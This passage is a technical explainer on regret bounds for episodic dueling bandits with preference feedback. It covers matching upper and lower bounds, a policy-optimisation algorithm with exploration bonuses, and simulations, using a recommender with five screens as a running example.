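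up to logarithmic factors. This holds for a learner that knows the transition probabilities, with at least three steps per episode, five arms and $2H$ states. Algorithm 1 achieves this rate, and their lower bound shows that no other algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithms. If the next state never depends on the pair, the corresponding rate is

$$\min\big\{HT,\;(H^2SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big\}.$$

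For a recommender with five screens per session, the factor $H^{1/3}$ is about 1.7. Because average regret falls as $T^{-1/3}$, offsetting this factor takes $H$ times as many sessions, or five times as many here.

The term $HT$ is the largest regret possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of the two terms until $T$ reaches $SK$, so with 50 states and ten items, a learner may achieve almost nothing in its first 500 sessions. When transitions don't depend on the pair, this period lasts only $SK/H$ sessions, or 100.

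### One dueling bandit per state

Suppose the items visitors see don't affect which context they move to next, as when newspaper readers go through the sections in their own order. The policy then has no effect on how often each state is visited, and a bad pair does harm only on the screen where it appears. The learner can treat each state as a separate dueling bandit.

Tsuchiya and colleagues handle this case by running a separate copy of Dueling-EXP3 at each state, which learns only from the comparisons made there. Drawing the two arms independently is harmless here because the draws can't affect the next state. The number of visits to a state isn't known in advance, so each copy restarts in phases of doubling length and sets its parameters for each phase. After $n$ visits to its state, a copy's regret is at most of order $(K\log K)^{1/3}n^{2/3}$.

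If $q(s)$ is the probability that an episode visits state $s$, the copy at $s$ gets about $q(s)T$ visits. The total regret is then at most of order

$$(K\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\sum_s q(s)^{2/3}.$$

The visit probabilities $q(s)$ add up to $H$, because each episode makes $H$ comparisons. The sum $\sum_s q(s)^{2/3}$ is therefore largest when all $S$ states are equally likely, with $q(s)=H/S$, where it equals $S(H/S)^{2/3}=(H^2S)^{1/3}$. This gives the rate $(H^2SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to the logarithmic factor. The learner never has to use the transition probabilities.

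To show that no algorithm can do better, Tsuchiya and colleagues use random transitions like those in their lower bound for observed losses, which give each state about $T'=HT/S$ visits. At each state, the adversary places the two-group matrix of Saha and colleagues, with or without a special arm. It chooses independently at each state, so the learner can't use results from one state to learn about another. Regret is therefore of order $K^{1/3}T'^{2/3}$ at each of the $S$ states, for a total of order $S\,K^{1/3}(HT/S)^{2/3} = (H^2SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

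Algorithm 1 also reaches this rate if it explores more often. A uniform comparison now adds at most 1 to the loss instead of up to $H$, so the exploration term in the regret bound falls from $\rho H^2T$ to $\rho HT$, and the best exploration rate $\rho$ is larger by a factor of $H^{2/3}$. Proving a larger lower bound therefore requires an environment in which exploration also increases the loss in later steps of the episode.

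### An environment where one bad item spoils the session

Tsuchiya and colleagues construct an environment that exactly fits the larger recommender from the previous section, which has ten items, five screens and 50 states. After the first screen, the visitor turns out to be one of six types, each equally likely whatever the first screen showed. Each type has its own chain of states for the other four screens, with an "engaged" and a "bored" state for each screen. These 48 states, plus the start and end states, make 50.

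Engaged visitors' preferences follow the two-group matrix, with five good items and five bad ones. Only the second and third screens may have a special item, which beats each bad item with probability $0.9+2\varepsilon$ instead of 0.9. Bored visitors are indifferent among all ten items, so every pair has a loss of 1/2.

Visitors arrive at the second screen engaged and stay engaged unless the pair on the second or third screen includes a bad item, which leaves them bored for the rest of the session. The pairs on the last two screens don't affect the visitor's state.

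The adversary decides where the special items are before learning starts. For each type of visitor and each of the two screens, it tosses a coin. If the coin comes up heads, there is no special item; otherwise it picks one of the five good items at random to be special. The learner may know everything about this environment except the results of these draws. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help it find the special items, because those probabilities are the same whatever the draws are.

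As in the one-state problem, the learner can identify a special item only by comparing good items with bad ones. A good item has a Borda loss of 0.3 and a bad one 0.7, so a mixed pair has a loss of 0.5. The table shows how much each informative comparison adds to the loss, leaving out terms of size $\varepsilon$.

| Good item against bad item | On that screen | On later screens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
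| Second screen | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third screen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Any screen, if the next state ignored the pair | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Tsuchiya and colleagues call the bored states "penalty states", though their loss of 1/2 is just the average loss over all pairs at any state. The learner can lower its loss by 0.2 by showing good items, but only when the visitor is engaged.

In general, the environment has $M$ chains, where $M$ is about $S/(2H)$. The first $L$ layers of each chain may contain special arms, and the last $R$ layers only prolong the penalty. Both $L$ and $R$ are about $H/2$. If the last layers also contained special arms, the learner could look for them there and lose little, because few steps of the episode would remain. The design requires conditions on $H$ and $S$ because a chain needs at least one layer of each kind after the starting state, and even a single chain with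 its start and end states takes up $2H$ states.

### Searching against settling

Consider one engaged state on a screen that may have a special arm. Its chain receives about $T'=T/M$ episodes. Finding the special arm takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ informative comparisons, and each of these is followed by at least $R$ penalty steps, which add at least $R/5$ to the loss. A learner that settles for an ordinary good arm loses $\varepsilon$ per visit instead. The regret from this state is therefore at least of order

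$$\min\Big\{\varepsilon T',\;\frac{RK}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

The adversary does best with $\varepsilon=(RK/T')^{1/3}$, which makes both terms $(RK)^{1/3}T'^{2/3}$. Adding up over the $LM$ states that may have a special arm gives

$$LM\,(RK)^{1/3}\Big(\frac TM\Big)^{2/3}=L\,(MRK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The product $MR$ is about $S/4$, since the $H$ in the length of the penalty cancels the $H$ in the number of chains. The remaining factor $L$ is about $H/2$, so the result is of order $H(SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or equivalently $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

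When the compared pair changes the next state, an informative comparison adds about $H$ times as much regret as when transitions don't depend on the pair. Total regret grows only by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, because the learner can search less and settle for a slightly worse arm. If each comparison adds regret $c$, balancing $\varepsilon T'$ against $cK/\varepsilon^2$ gives $(cK)^{1/3}T'^{2/3}$, which grows with the cube root of $c$.

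The same reasoning suggests that if a bad item bored visitors for $d$ screens instead of the whole session, each informative comparison would add about $d$ to the regret, and the extra factor would be about $d^{1/3}$. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove results only for the two extremes, where the pair has no effect on later states or can affect the whole episode.

### Why the learner cannot find the special arm more cheaply

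A learner could also mix searching and settling. The proof covers every such learner by using a change of measure, which compares how the same learner behaves in two environments that are hard to tell apart. Saha and colleagues used the same method for a single state.

Take one state $x$ that may have a special arm, and hold the preferences at all other states fixed. In the baseline environment, no arm at $x$ is special. In environment $m$, arm $m$ is. Let $N_m$ be the number of times the learner shows arm $m$ against itself at $x$, calculated from its policies' visit probabilities. The learner follows the same rules in both environments, so it can treat arm $m$ differently only if its observations differ. They can differ only because of duels at $x$ between arm $m$ and the bad arms. If $B_m$ is the expected number of such duels in the baseline environment, then

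$$\frac{\mathbb E_m[N_m]}{T'}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_0[N_m]}{T'}+\sqrt{\frac{D_m}{2}},\qquad D_m\le 85\,\varepsilon^2B_m .$$

Here $\mathbb E_0$ and $\mathbb E_m$ are expectations in the baseline environment and in environment $m$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_m$ measures how well all of the learner's observations together distinguish the two environments. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ten informative duels, the square root is at most about 0.21. If, when arm $m$ is ordinary, the learner shows it against itself in 20% of the episodes that enter the chain, it can do so in at most 41% when the arm is special.

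The learner doesn't know which arm to test, so it has to divide its comparisons among about $K/2$ candidates. Let $B$ be the expected number of times it shows a pair containing a bad arm at $x$ in the baseline environment. Averaged over the candidates, $B_m$ is at most about $2B/K$. The candidates also have to share the visits to $x$, so a learner that guesses will usually miss the special arm. The proof needs at least five arms here because with very few candidates, a guess would be right too often.

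There is a special arm at $x$ with probability 1/2. Tsuchiya and colleagues show that these cases contribute at least

$$\varepsilon T'\Big(\frac1{10}-2.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{B/K}\Big)$$

to the expected regret. This is of order $\varepsilon T'$ unless $B$ is of order $K/\varepsilon^2$.

The other half of the time, there is no special arm at $x$. Each of the $B$ pairs with a bad arm then adds at least $R/5$ to the loss, so this case contributes at least $RB/10$ on average. Because a coin toss decides whether there is a special arm, the learner can't tell in advance whether to search. If it searches enough to find special arms where they exist, it also incurs this loss where they don't.

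Summed over all $LM$ states, each of these two contributions is a lower bound on the total regret, so together they are at most twice the regret:

$$2\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]\;\ge\;\sum_x\Big(\frac{\varepsilon T'}{10}-2.8\,\varepsilon^2T'\sqrt{\frac{B_x}{K}}+\frac{R\,B_x}{10}\Big),$$

where $B_x$ is the value of $B$ at state $x$, averaged over the draws at the other states. The learner's behaviour determines $B_x$. Searching more makes the negative term larger, but that term grows only like $\sqrt{B_x}$, while the cost of searching grows like $B_x$. Even at the value of $B_x$ that is best for the learner, the last two terms add up to no less than a constant times $-\varepsilon^4T'^2/(KR)$. If $\varepsilon$ is a small enough multiple of $(KR/T')^{1/3}$, this cancels at most half of the first term. The regret is then at least of order $\varepsilon T'$ per state, as in the informal argument.

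This bounds the average regret over the adversary's random draws. Some draw must be at least as bad as the average, and an adversary that knows the algorithm can choose it.

The constants are very small. For the recommender with 50 states, after a million sessions, the best $\varepsilon$ in the proof is about 0.0053 and the guaranteed regret is about 400, or 0.0004 per session. The upper bound for Algorithm 1 is 2.03 per session. The theorem establishes how the worst-case regret grows with $H$, $S$, $K$ and $T$, but gives little information about its size.

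Tsuchiya and colleagues also ran Algorithm 1 on small versions of this environment. With three steps, six states and six arms, regret grew roughly like $T^{0.65}$ over 300,000, one million and three million episodes. In another experiment, they increased $H$ from 3 to 17 while keeping 34 states, six arms and 20,000 episodes. The regret per step changed little, which is consistent with total regret proportional to $H$. If total regret grew like $H^{2/3}$, the regret per step would have fallen by about 44%. This supports the theory only weakly, because the number of chains also fell from eight to one and the learning rate was 64 times the one in the theorem.

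### The preferences in the hard case never change

As in the one-state problem, the adversary acts only once, drawing the special arms before the first episode. Every preference probability then stays the same for all $T$ episodes, so the lower bound applies even to a recommender whose visitors' tastes never change.

The upper bound for Algorithm 1 holds for every sequence of preferences, whether fixed or changing. Apart from constants, it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $(\log(SK))^{1/3}$, which is about 1.8 with 50 states and ten arms. Changing the preferences can therefore increase the worst-case rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

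This applies to the worst fixed preferences, and others may be much easier. The hard environment depends on $T$, because the adversary makes $\varepsilon$ smaller when there are more episodes. If $\varepsilon$ stayed fixed as $T$ grew, a learner that knew the design could search until it had almost certainly found the special arms, then stop searching. Its regret would be of order $HSK/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, which is far below $T^{2/3}$ for large $T$.

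With a single state, a learner can benefit from stable preferences without knowing beforehand that they are stable. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives an algorithm, SA-MiDEX, for problems where the learner shows two or more arms and sees only the winner. It starts by assuming that preferences are fixed and gradually eliminates arms with low Borda scores, while checking whether the results vary more than expected by chance. If they do, it switches permanently to an EXP3-type method.

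When preferences really are fixed, the main term in its regret bound is

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{K\log(KT)}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best Borda score and that of arm $i$. Against an adversary, its regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$ for large $T$, up to logarithms. The algorithm of Saha and colleagues for a clear favourite has a better bound, by a factor of about $K$ when all the gaps are equal, but that bound holds only if one arm stays ahead throughout. In their 2025 version, Tsuchiya and colleagues left fixed preferences in the state-wise model to future work, along with the question of whether one algorithm could do well in both cases.

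### How the bounds met

The upper and lower bounds in the 2025 version did not match. The table gives the average regret per session that each rate implies for the recommender with 50 states, ten items and five screens after a million sessions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Rate | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 lower bound | $(H^2SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.23 |
| 2025 upper bound | $(H^2S^2K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.85 |
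| 2026 upper and lower bounds | $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.40 |

In 2025, Tsuchiya and colleagues wrote that they believed the lower bound could not be improved, and they suggested looking for a better algorithm or a sharper analysis. The 2026 revision lowered the upper bound, as they expected, but it also raised the lower bound by a factor of $H^{1/3}$.

The 2025 proof used an environment whose random transitions did not depend on the compared pair, much like the one for separate dueling bandits above. Such an environment cannot give a higher rate, because running Dueling-EXP3 at each state achieves $(H^2SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ there, up to logarithmic factors.

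The belief was reasonable, given what happens when the learner sees its losses. Random transitions that ignore the action already give a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, which matches the best upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so letting actions influence the next state makes almost no difference to the worst-case rate. A learner that sees its losses gets the information it needs from ordinary play, so the adversary gains little by penalizing bad actions. With comparisons, the learner has to include bad actions in its comparisons to find the best one, and the adversary can make each of those comparisons affect the rest of the episode.

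## Can the learner avoid optimising over all states at once?

Before every episode, Algorithm 1 solves a convex optimisation problem over occupancy measures. For the recommender with 50 states and ten items, it chooses about 5,000 numbers, one for each state and pair of items, subject to flow equations that link the layers. Policy optimisation avoids this by updating the policy separately at each state with a simple formula. It is among the most widely used methods in reinforcement learning, with successes in computer games and robotics (Luo, Wei and Lee, 2021, *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*).

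Algorithm 2 of Tsuchiya and colleagues applies policy optimisation to comparisons when the learner knows the transitions. Its regret bound also grows like $T^{2/3}$, but is worse than the optimal rate by a factor of about $H^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. With five screens and ten items, this factor is about 8.

### One bandit problem per state

The Q-value of a pair includes its effect on the rest of the episode, so a learner that knew the Q-values could choose at each state without looking at the others. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, turns this idea into an exact formula. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi^*$,

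$$V^{\pi}(s_0;\ell)-V^{\pi^*}(s_0;\ell)=\sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi^*(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a;\ell).$$

If $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in hindsight, the inner sum is the regret of a bandit problem at state $s$, where the loss of each pair is its Q-value under $\pi$. A learner with low regret in all of these problems has low regret overall.

If the three-item recommender still draws every pair at random under the original preferences, it loses 0.5 on each screen, or 1.0 per session. The best policy shows (2,2) twice and loses 0.75. The lemma splits this 0.25 difference across the two states that the best policy visits. In "engaged", showing (2,2) loses 0.2 instead of 0.5, which contributes 0.3. On the first screen, showing (2,2) and then continuing with random pairs loses $0.55+0.5=1.05$ instead of 1.0, which contributes $-0.05$.

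The negative number indicates a difficulty. As long as the second screen is random, the best choice on the first screen is (1,1), with a Q-value of 0.9. A learner that updates each state separately will therefore start to favour (1,1), which leaves visitors bored and gives it fewer chances to learn what engaged visitors like. (2,2) becomes the better first choice only when the learner's expected loss with engaged visitors has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.35.

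The example also shows why each state needs a bandit algorithm that can handle changing losses, even if visitors' preferences never change. The Q-values on the first screen change whenever the learner changes what it does on the second.

### The algorithm

Algorithm 2 keeps a base policy $\bar\pi_t$, which starts out uniform at every state. Each episode proceeds as follows.

1. It mixes the base policy with uniform exploration to get the policy $\pi_t$ and calculates the visit probabilities $q_t$ of $\pi_t$.
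2. It calculates a bonus $M_t(s,a)$ for every state and pair, which is larger for pairs that lead to rarely visited states.
3. At each state it reaches, it makes a uniform comparison with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise follows $\bar\pi_t$.
4. It estimates losses from the uniform comparisons and combines them into estimates of the Q-values.
5. It updates the base policy at every state, using the estimated Q-values minus the bonuses.

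The mixture in the first step is

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t(a\mid s)+\frac{\gamma}{A}.$$

Algorithm 1 has to build exploration into the set it chooses from, so that the actual visit probabilities match the ones it computed. Algorithm 2 doesn't choose visit probabilities, so it can add exploration afterwards and then compute $q_t$ layer by layer from the starting state. As before, exploration adds at most $\gamma H^2$ to the expected loss per episode.

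The learner computes the loss estimate $\hat\ell_t(s,a)$ from the same uniform comparisons as in Algorithm 1, but doesn't divide it by the probability of visiting $s$. In the three-item recommender with $\gamma=0.1$, if arm 2 comes first and loses in state 2, the estimate for (2,2) is $K/\gamma=30$, however rarely the learner visits that state. Averaged over the episodes that visit a state, the estimate there equals the true loss.

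### Estimating Q-values

A Q-value consists of the loss of the pair now and the losses that follow. Algorithm 2 estimates the two parts from different data:

$$\hat Q_t(s,a)=\frac{\mathbb 1_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\hat\ell_t(s,a)+\mathbb 1_t(s,a)\,\hat L_t(s)}{q_t(s,a)+\delta}.$$

Here $\mathbb 1_t(s)$ is 1 if the episode visits $s$, and $\mathbb 1_t(s,a)$ is 1 if it also shows pair $a$ there. $\hat L_t(s)$ is the estimated total loss over the later steps of the episode, and $\delta$ is a small positive number.

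Any visit to $s$ can be informative about the immediate loss, whichever pair the learner showed. Since $q_t(s,a)=q_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)$, the factor $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ cancels. When $\delta$ is zero, this leaves $\hat\ell_t(s,a)/q_t(s)$, the estimate that Algorithm 1 uses.

The later losses depend on the state the pair leads to. A session that opened with (1,1) provides data about what happens with a bored visitor, but not about what would have followed (2,2). The second part of the estimate is therefore zero unless the learner showed pair $a$. When it did, dividing by $q_t(s,a)$ compensates for the episodes in which it didn't.

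When the learner sees its losses, this separation is unnecessary. Luo and colleagues add up the observed losses from $s$ to the end of the episode and divide the sum by the pair's probability plus a small constant. With comparisons, the learner has no observed losses to add up, and it may learn about a pair's loss from duels that do not involve that pair.

The number $\delta$ keeps the estimates from becoming extremely large for pairs that the learner rarely shows. It also makes them too low on average, by a fraction $\delta/(\delta+q_t(s,a))$ of the true Q-value. This fraction is close to zero for pairs that the learner often shows and close to one for pairs that it almost never shows. Underestimating the Q-values makes rarely shown pairs look better than they are, which encourages the learner to show them.

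### Why later losses are averages over pairs

For each later state $s'$ of the episode, the learner adds to $\hat L_t(s)$ the average estimated loss under its current policy,

$$\hat g_t(s')=\sum_{a'}\pi_t(a'\mid s')\,\hat\ell_t(s',a').$$

Adding $\hat\ell_t(s',a')$ for the pair that the learner actually showed at $s'$ may be simpler, but the expected value of this estimate is $(K+1)/4$ at every state, whatever visitors prefer and whatever the policy does. With three items, for example, the expected value is always 1. The estimate is non-zero only after a uniform comparison, when the pair shown is random rather than typical of the policy, and the result for that same pair determines the estimate. Averaged over all uniform comparisons, the first arm loses exactly half the time, because $p_t(s,i,j)+p_t(s,j,i)=1$.

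Giving more weight to the pairs the policy favours wouldn't solve the problem. If the policy always shows (2,2), only the uniform comparisons that drew (2,2) would count, and their results are coin flips.

The average avoids both problems because it applies one duel's result to all the pairs that the policy might have shown. Suppose the base policy always shows (2,2) to engaged visitors and $\gamma=0.1$. In about one in 150 visits to "engaged", the learner makes a uniform comparison in which arm 2 comes first and loses, and $\hat g_t$ is 28. In about one in 23 visits, arm 1 or arm 3 comes first and loses, and $\hat g_t$ is 1 because the policy rarely shows those arms. In all other visits, $\hat g_t$ is 0. The estimate $\hat g_t$ therefore averages 0.23, which is the policy's true expected loss in that state, with $0.9\times0.2$ coming from following the base policy and $0.1\times0.5$ from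 exploring.

### A bonus for rarely visited states

The performance difference lemma weights each state by how often the best policy visits it, but the accuracy of the learner's estimates depends on how often the learner visits it. In Algorithm 1, the learner's own visit probability appears both as the weight and in the denominator of the noise, so it cancels. With the lemma, the weight is the best policy's visit probability, which can be very different from the learner's, so the two don't cancel.

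Suppose the recommender has come to favour (1,1) on the first screen and shows other pairs only when it explores. With $\gamma=0.1$, a visitor becomes engaged in only 4.4% of sessions. The best policy reaches "engaged" every time, so the lemma gives errors there a weight of 1, although the learner has very little data about that state. Many analyses of policy optimisation assume that the ratio of the best policy's probability of reaching a state to the learner's, here 22.5, is not too large. Luo and colleagues removed the need for this assumption by giving the learner a bonus for going to poorly explored states.

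In Algorithm 2, the bonus starts from an upper bound on the error that the estimates at state $s$ can contribute:

$$m_t(s)=2\delta H\sum_a\frac{\bar\pi_t(a\mid s)}{q_t(s,a)+\delta}.$$

Half of this covers the downward bias that $\delta$ causes, and the other half covers the noise. Tsuchiya and colleagues make the halves equal by setting $\delta=2\eta(K/\gamma+H)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bonus of a pair is its Q-value when $m_t$ takes the place of the loss:

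$$M_t(s,a)=Q^{\pi_t}(s,a;m_t).$$

It therefore includes the uncertainty at every later state the pair might lead to. In the example, suppose that the learner still shows random pairs on the second screen and that $\delta=0.001$. The table leaves out the first screen's own part of the bonus, which is the same for all pairs and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

| First screen | Next state | Q-value | Bonus | Q-value minus bonus |
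|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | bored | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| (2,2) | engaged | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

(2,2) is the worse choice by its current Q-value, but the bonus makes it look much better. The learner therefore starts to show it more often and gathers data on engaged visitors. The bonus shrinks as the visits become more frequent, and by then the learner has had time to learn that engaged visitors like arm 2.

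The same subtraction solves the problem in the proof. Leaving exploration aside, the learner's bandit algorithms guarantee that

$$\sum_{t,s}q^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_t(a\mid s)-\pi^*(a\mid s)\big)\big(Q^{\pi_t}(s,a;\ell_t)-M_t(s,a)\big)\ \le\ R+\sum_tV^{\pi^*}(s_0;m_t)$$

on average, where $R$ stands for terms that don't depend on rare visits. The last sum is the dangerous one, because $\pi^*$ may often visit states where $m_t$ is large. But $M_t$ is itself a Q-function, so the performance difference lemma applies to it too. The left-hand side equals the regret minus $\sum_t\big(V^{\pi_t}(s_0;m_t)-V^{\pi^*}(s_0;m_t)\big)$. The terms with $\pi^*$ and $m_t$ are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

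$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\ \le\ R+\sum_tV^{\pi_t}(s_0;m_t).$$

The errors are now weighted by the learner's own visit probabilities, which cancel the denominators. If $\gamma\le1/2$, each episode adds at most $4\delta HSA$, no matter how rarely the learner visits some states.

Luo and colleagues point out that bonuses change the quantities that the bandit algorithms work with, which adds errors that might require larger bonuses, and so on. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues multiply the bonus from the next layer by $1+1/H$ at each step back towards the start. The bonuses at each layer are then large enough to cover the errors in the next one, including those that the bonuses cause. Over $H$ layers, the product of the extra factors is less than 3. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave the factor out of the version of Algorithm 2 for known transitions. There the bonus never exceeds $2H^2$, so they can bound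 its effect directly by a term that matters less as $T$ grows.

For learners that observe their losses, this method reduced the regret of policy optimisation from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$. With comparisons, $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate, and the bonus is used to keep rarely visited states from pushing the regret above it.

### The update

At every state, the learner multiplies the probability of each pair by a factor and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

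$$\bar\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \bar\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,(\hat Q_t(s,a)-M_t(s,a))}.$$

This is FTRL with entropy at a single state, and it has the same exponential form as EXP3. The only constraint is that the probabilities at a state add up to one, so the solution has a closed form and the learner doesn't need a numerical solver. The remaining computation is a forward pass through the layers to find the visit probabilities and a backward pass to find the bonuses.

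The states still influence one another only through the Q-values and the bonuses. If engaged visitors start to do well, sessions that begin with (2,2) have lower estimated later losses, and the policy at the first screen gradually shifts towards (2,2). Algorithm 1 makes such adjustments on all screens at once. Algorithm 2 also changes the policy at states that the latest episode missed, because their bonuses are nonzero even though their estimated Q-values for that episode are zero.

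### How much worse is the guarantee?

Adding everything up, Tsuchiya and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]\le\underbrace{\gamma H^2T}_{\text{exploration}}+\underbrace{\frac{H\log A}{\eta}}_{\text{slow start}}+\underbrace{\frac{8\eta HSK^3T}{\gamma}}_{\text{noisy estimates}}+\underbrace{\eta T\,(81H^5+8H^2SK^2)}_{\text{lower order}}.$$

With suitable choices of $\gamma$ and $\eta$, this is of order

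$$(H^4SK^3\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+\big(H^3+H^{3/2}K\sqrt S\big)\sqrt{T\log K},$$

and the first term dominates when $T$ is large.

The exploration and slow-start terms are essentially the same as for Algorithm 1. Apart from constants, the noise term is larger by a factor of $HK^2$ than Algorithm 1's $\eta SKT/(2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the exploration rate. The whole increase comes from the part of the Q estimate that covers later losses. The part that covers the immediate loss would alone add noise of order $K/\gamma$ per state, as in Algorithm 1, because one duel informs the estimates of many pairs. But the learner estimates the losses that follow a pair only from episodes that showed that pair, so each of the $K^2$ pairs contributes its own noise. The factor of $H$ arises because the estimate of later losses is a sum of up to $H-1$ noisy loss estimates.

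After tuning, regret increases by $H^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading terms give the following average regret per session for the recommender with five screens, 50 states and ten items.

| | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Algorithm 2 | 3.15 | 0.315 |

To reach the same level, Algorithm 2 needs $HK^2=500$ times as many sessions, and the constants in the proof widen this gap. A recommender that always shows random pairs incurs regret of at most 2.25 per session. The full bound for Algorithm 2 falls below this only after several billion sessions, compared with about 730,000 for Algorithm 1.

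In 2025 the bound for policy optimisation was about $(H^6SK^5)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, nearly 14 times as large as the new one for this recommender. But it grew only like $S^{1/3}$, while the bound for the older version of Algorithm 1 grew like $S^{2/3}$, so policy optimisation had the better guarantee when there were extremely many states. It has lost this advantage because the bound for the 2026 version of Algorithm 1 also grows like $S^{1/3}$. Its remaining advantages are faster computation and the prospect of handling environments with too many states to list. Luo and colleagues extend policy optimisation with observed losses to infinitely many states, provided that the Q-values are linear in a known set of features and the learner has a simulator of the transitions.

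Tsuchiya and colleagues leave open whether policy optimisation can close the gap. Their lower bound applies to all algorithms, so it doesn't show that policy optimisation must do worse than Algorithm 1.

### A similar gap with observed losses

Policy optimisation also used to have a weaker guarantee when the learner sees its losses. With known transitions, the method of Luo and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, up to logarithms, which is $H$ times the lower bound of $\sqrt{HSAT}$. Li and Tsuchiya (October 2026) showed in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* that updating each state separately need not add this factor of $H$.

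They trace it to how earlier proofs bound the noise at each state separately. A Q-value at the first step includes the losses of all later steps, and a Q-value at the second step includes most of the same losses, so these proofs count them repeatedly.

Their algorithm first estimates the individual losses. It then computes Q-values backwards through the layers from the transition probabilities, instead of adding up what happened after each pair. In place of the ordinary average over actions, it uses the regularised value

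$$\hat V_t(s)=-\frac1\eta\log\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\hat Q_t(s,a)}.$$

This value is never above the average Q-value at a state, and the gap grows as the Q-values there differ more. The reduction carries over to earlier layers and acts as a built-in bonus, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate one. The update at each state is still a simple exponential formula, but Li and Tsuchiya show that together the updates solve a single optimisation problem over occupancy measures, in which the penalty depends on how much the policy changes at each state. They can therefore analyse all the states jointly and count each loss only once.

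With known transitions, their regret is of order $\sqrt{HS(H+A)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound when $H$ is at most of order $A$, as in a recommender with five screens and 100 pairs.

These theorems are about observed losses. Li and Tsuchiya mention comparisons only as another setting where policy optimisation has a worse bound, citing the 2025 results, and don't prove a new bound for that setting. Their result also doesn't directly show whether the factor $K^{2/3}$ can be removed, because with observed losses the older bound for policy optimisation already grew with the number of actions at the same rate as the lower bound.

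### What happens in simulations

Tsuchiya and colleagues tested both algorithms on small versions of the environment from their lower bound. Both algorithms knew the transitions.

To see how regret grows with the number of episodes, they used the smallest environment that their theorem allows, with three steps, six states and six arms. Only one state has preferences that the learner might need to discover. At that state, either one of the three good arms is special or no arm is. For each number of episodes, they ran each algorithm four times with no special arm and twice with each of the three good arms as the special one. They then weighted the results of these ten runs by the probabilities that the lower bound assigns to each case.

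Both algorithms ran for 300,000, one million and three million episodes, and Algorithm 2 also ran for ten million and 30 million. If regret is proportional to $T^x$, then $x$ is the slope of a line through the results on logarithmic axes. According to the theory, $x$ should be about $2/3$.

| | Range of $T$ | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | $3\times10^5$ to $3\times10^6$ | 0.65 |
| Algorithm 2 | $3\times10^5$ to $3\times10^7$ | 0.78 |

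For Algorithm 2, the exponent between neighbouring values of $T$ fell from 0.85 to 0.72, so it was approaching $2/3$ but hadn't reached it after 30 million episodes. For Algorithm 1, the close agreement with theory rests on only three points. Each value of $T$ had its own runs, settings and environment, because the special arm's advantage gets smaller as $T$ grows, so the results don't trace the progress of a single learner.

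By the formulas that Tsuchiya and colleagues used, Algorithm 1 explored, by making a uniform comparison, at about 3% of the states it visited in the runs with 300,000 episodes, and Algorithm 2 did so at about 35%. With 30 million episodes, Algorithm 2 still explored at about 7% of the states it visited.

In a second set of experiments, they kept the number of episodes at 20,000 and varied the problem size, with ten random draws for each of ten configurations. The table shows the regret per step, which is the total regret divided by $HT$.

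| Varied | Values | Held fixed | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States $S$ | 10, 18, 34, 66 | $H=5$, $K=6$ | rises | rises |
| Steps $H$ | 3, 5, 9, 17 | $S=34$, $K=6$ | changes little | falls slightly |
| Arms $K$ | 6, 8, 12, 16 | $H=5$, $S=34$ | rises | rises |

The increases with $S$ and $K$ are in the direction that the theory predicts. The result for $H$ is more surprising, since regret per step would grow like $H^{1/3}$, or by 78% between 3 and 17 steps, if it followed the leading term of Algorithm 2's bound. This is only weak evidence against the extra factor of $H^{1/3}$, because the number of chains changed along with $H$, and 20,000 episodes are too few for the theorem's bound to be very informative. The exploration rate that the theorem prescribes would have made Algorithm 2 draw a random pair at half of all visits in nine of the ten configurations, so Tsuchiya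 and colleagues multiplied the rate by 0.14 in these experiments.

They also timed 20,000 episodes in five configurations, with five repetitions each. Both algorithms ran on a single processor thread, in the same environment and with the same random numbers. Algorithm 2 was faster every time. Algorithm 1 typically took 4.8 to 17.1 times as long, depending on the configuration. These ratios depend on how well each program was written, but one would expect Algorithm 2 to be faster because it replaces a numerical solver with a formula.

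Whether saving computation is worth the extra episodes depends on how hard episodes are to collect. In a computer simulation, episodes are easy to generate, and computing time may be the main constraint. For a recommender, each episode is a real visitor's session, so a slower calculation between sessions would be worthwhile if it meant fewer sessions were needed.

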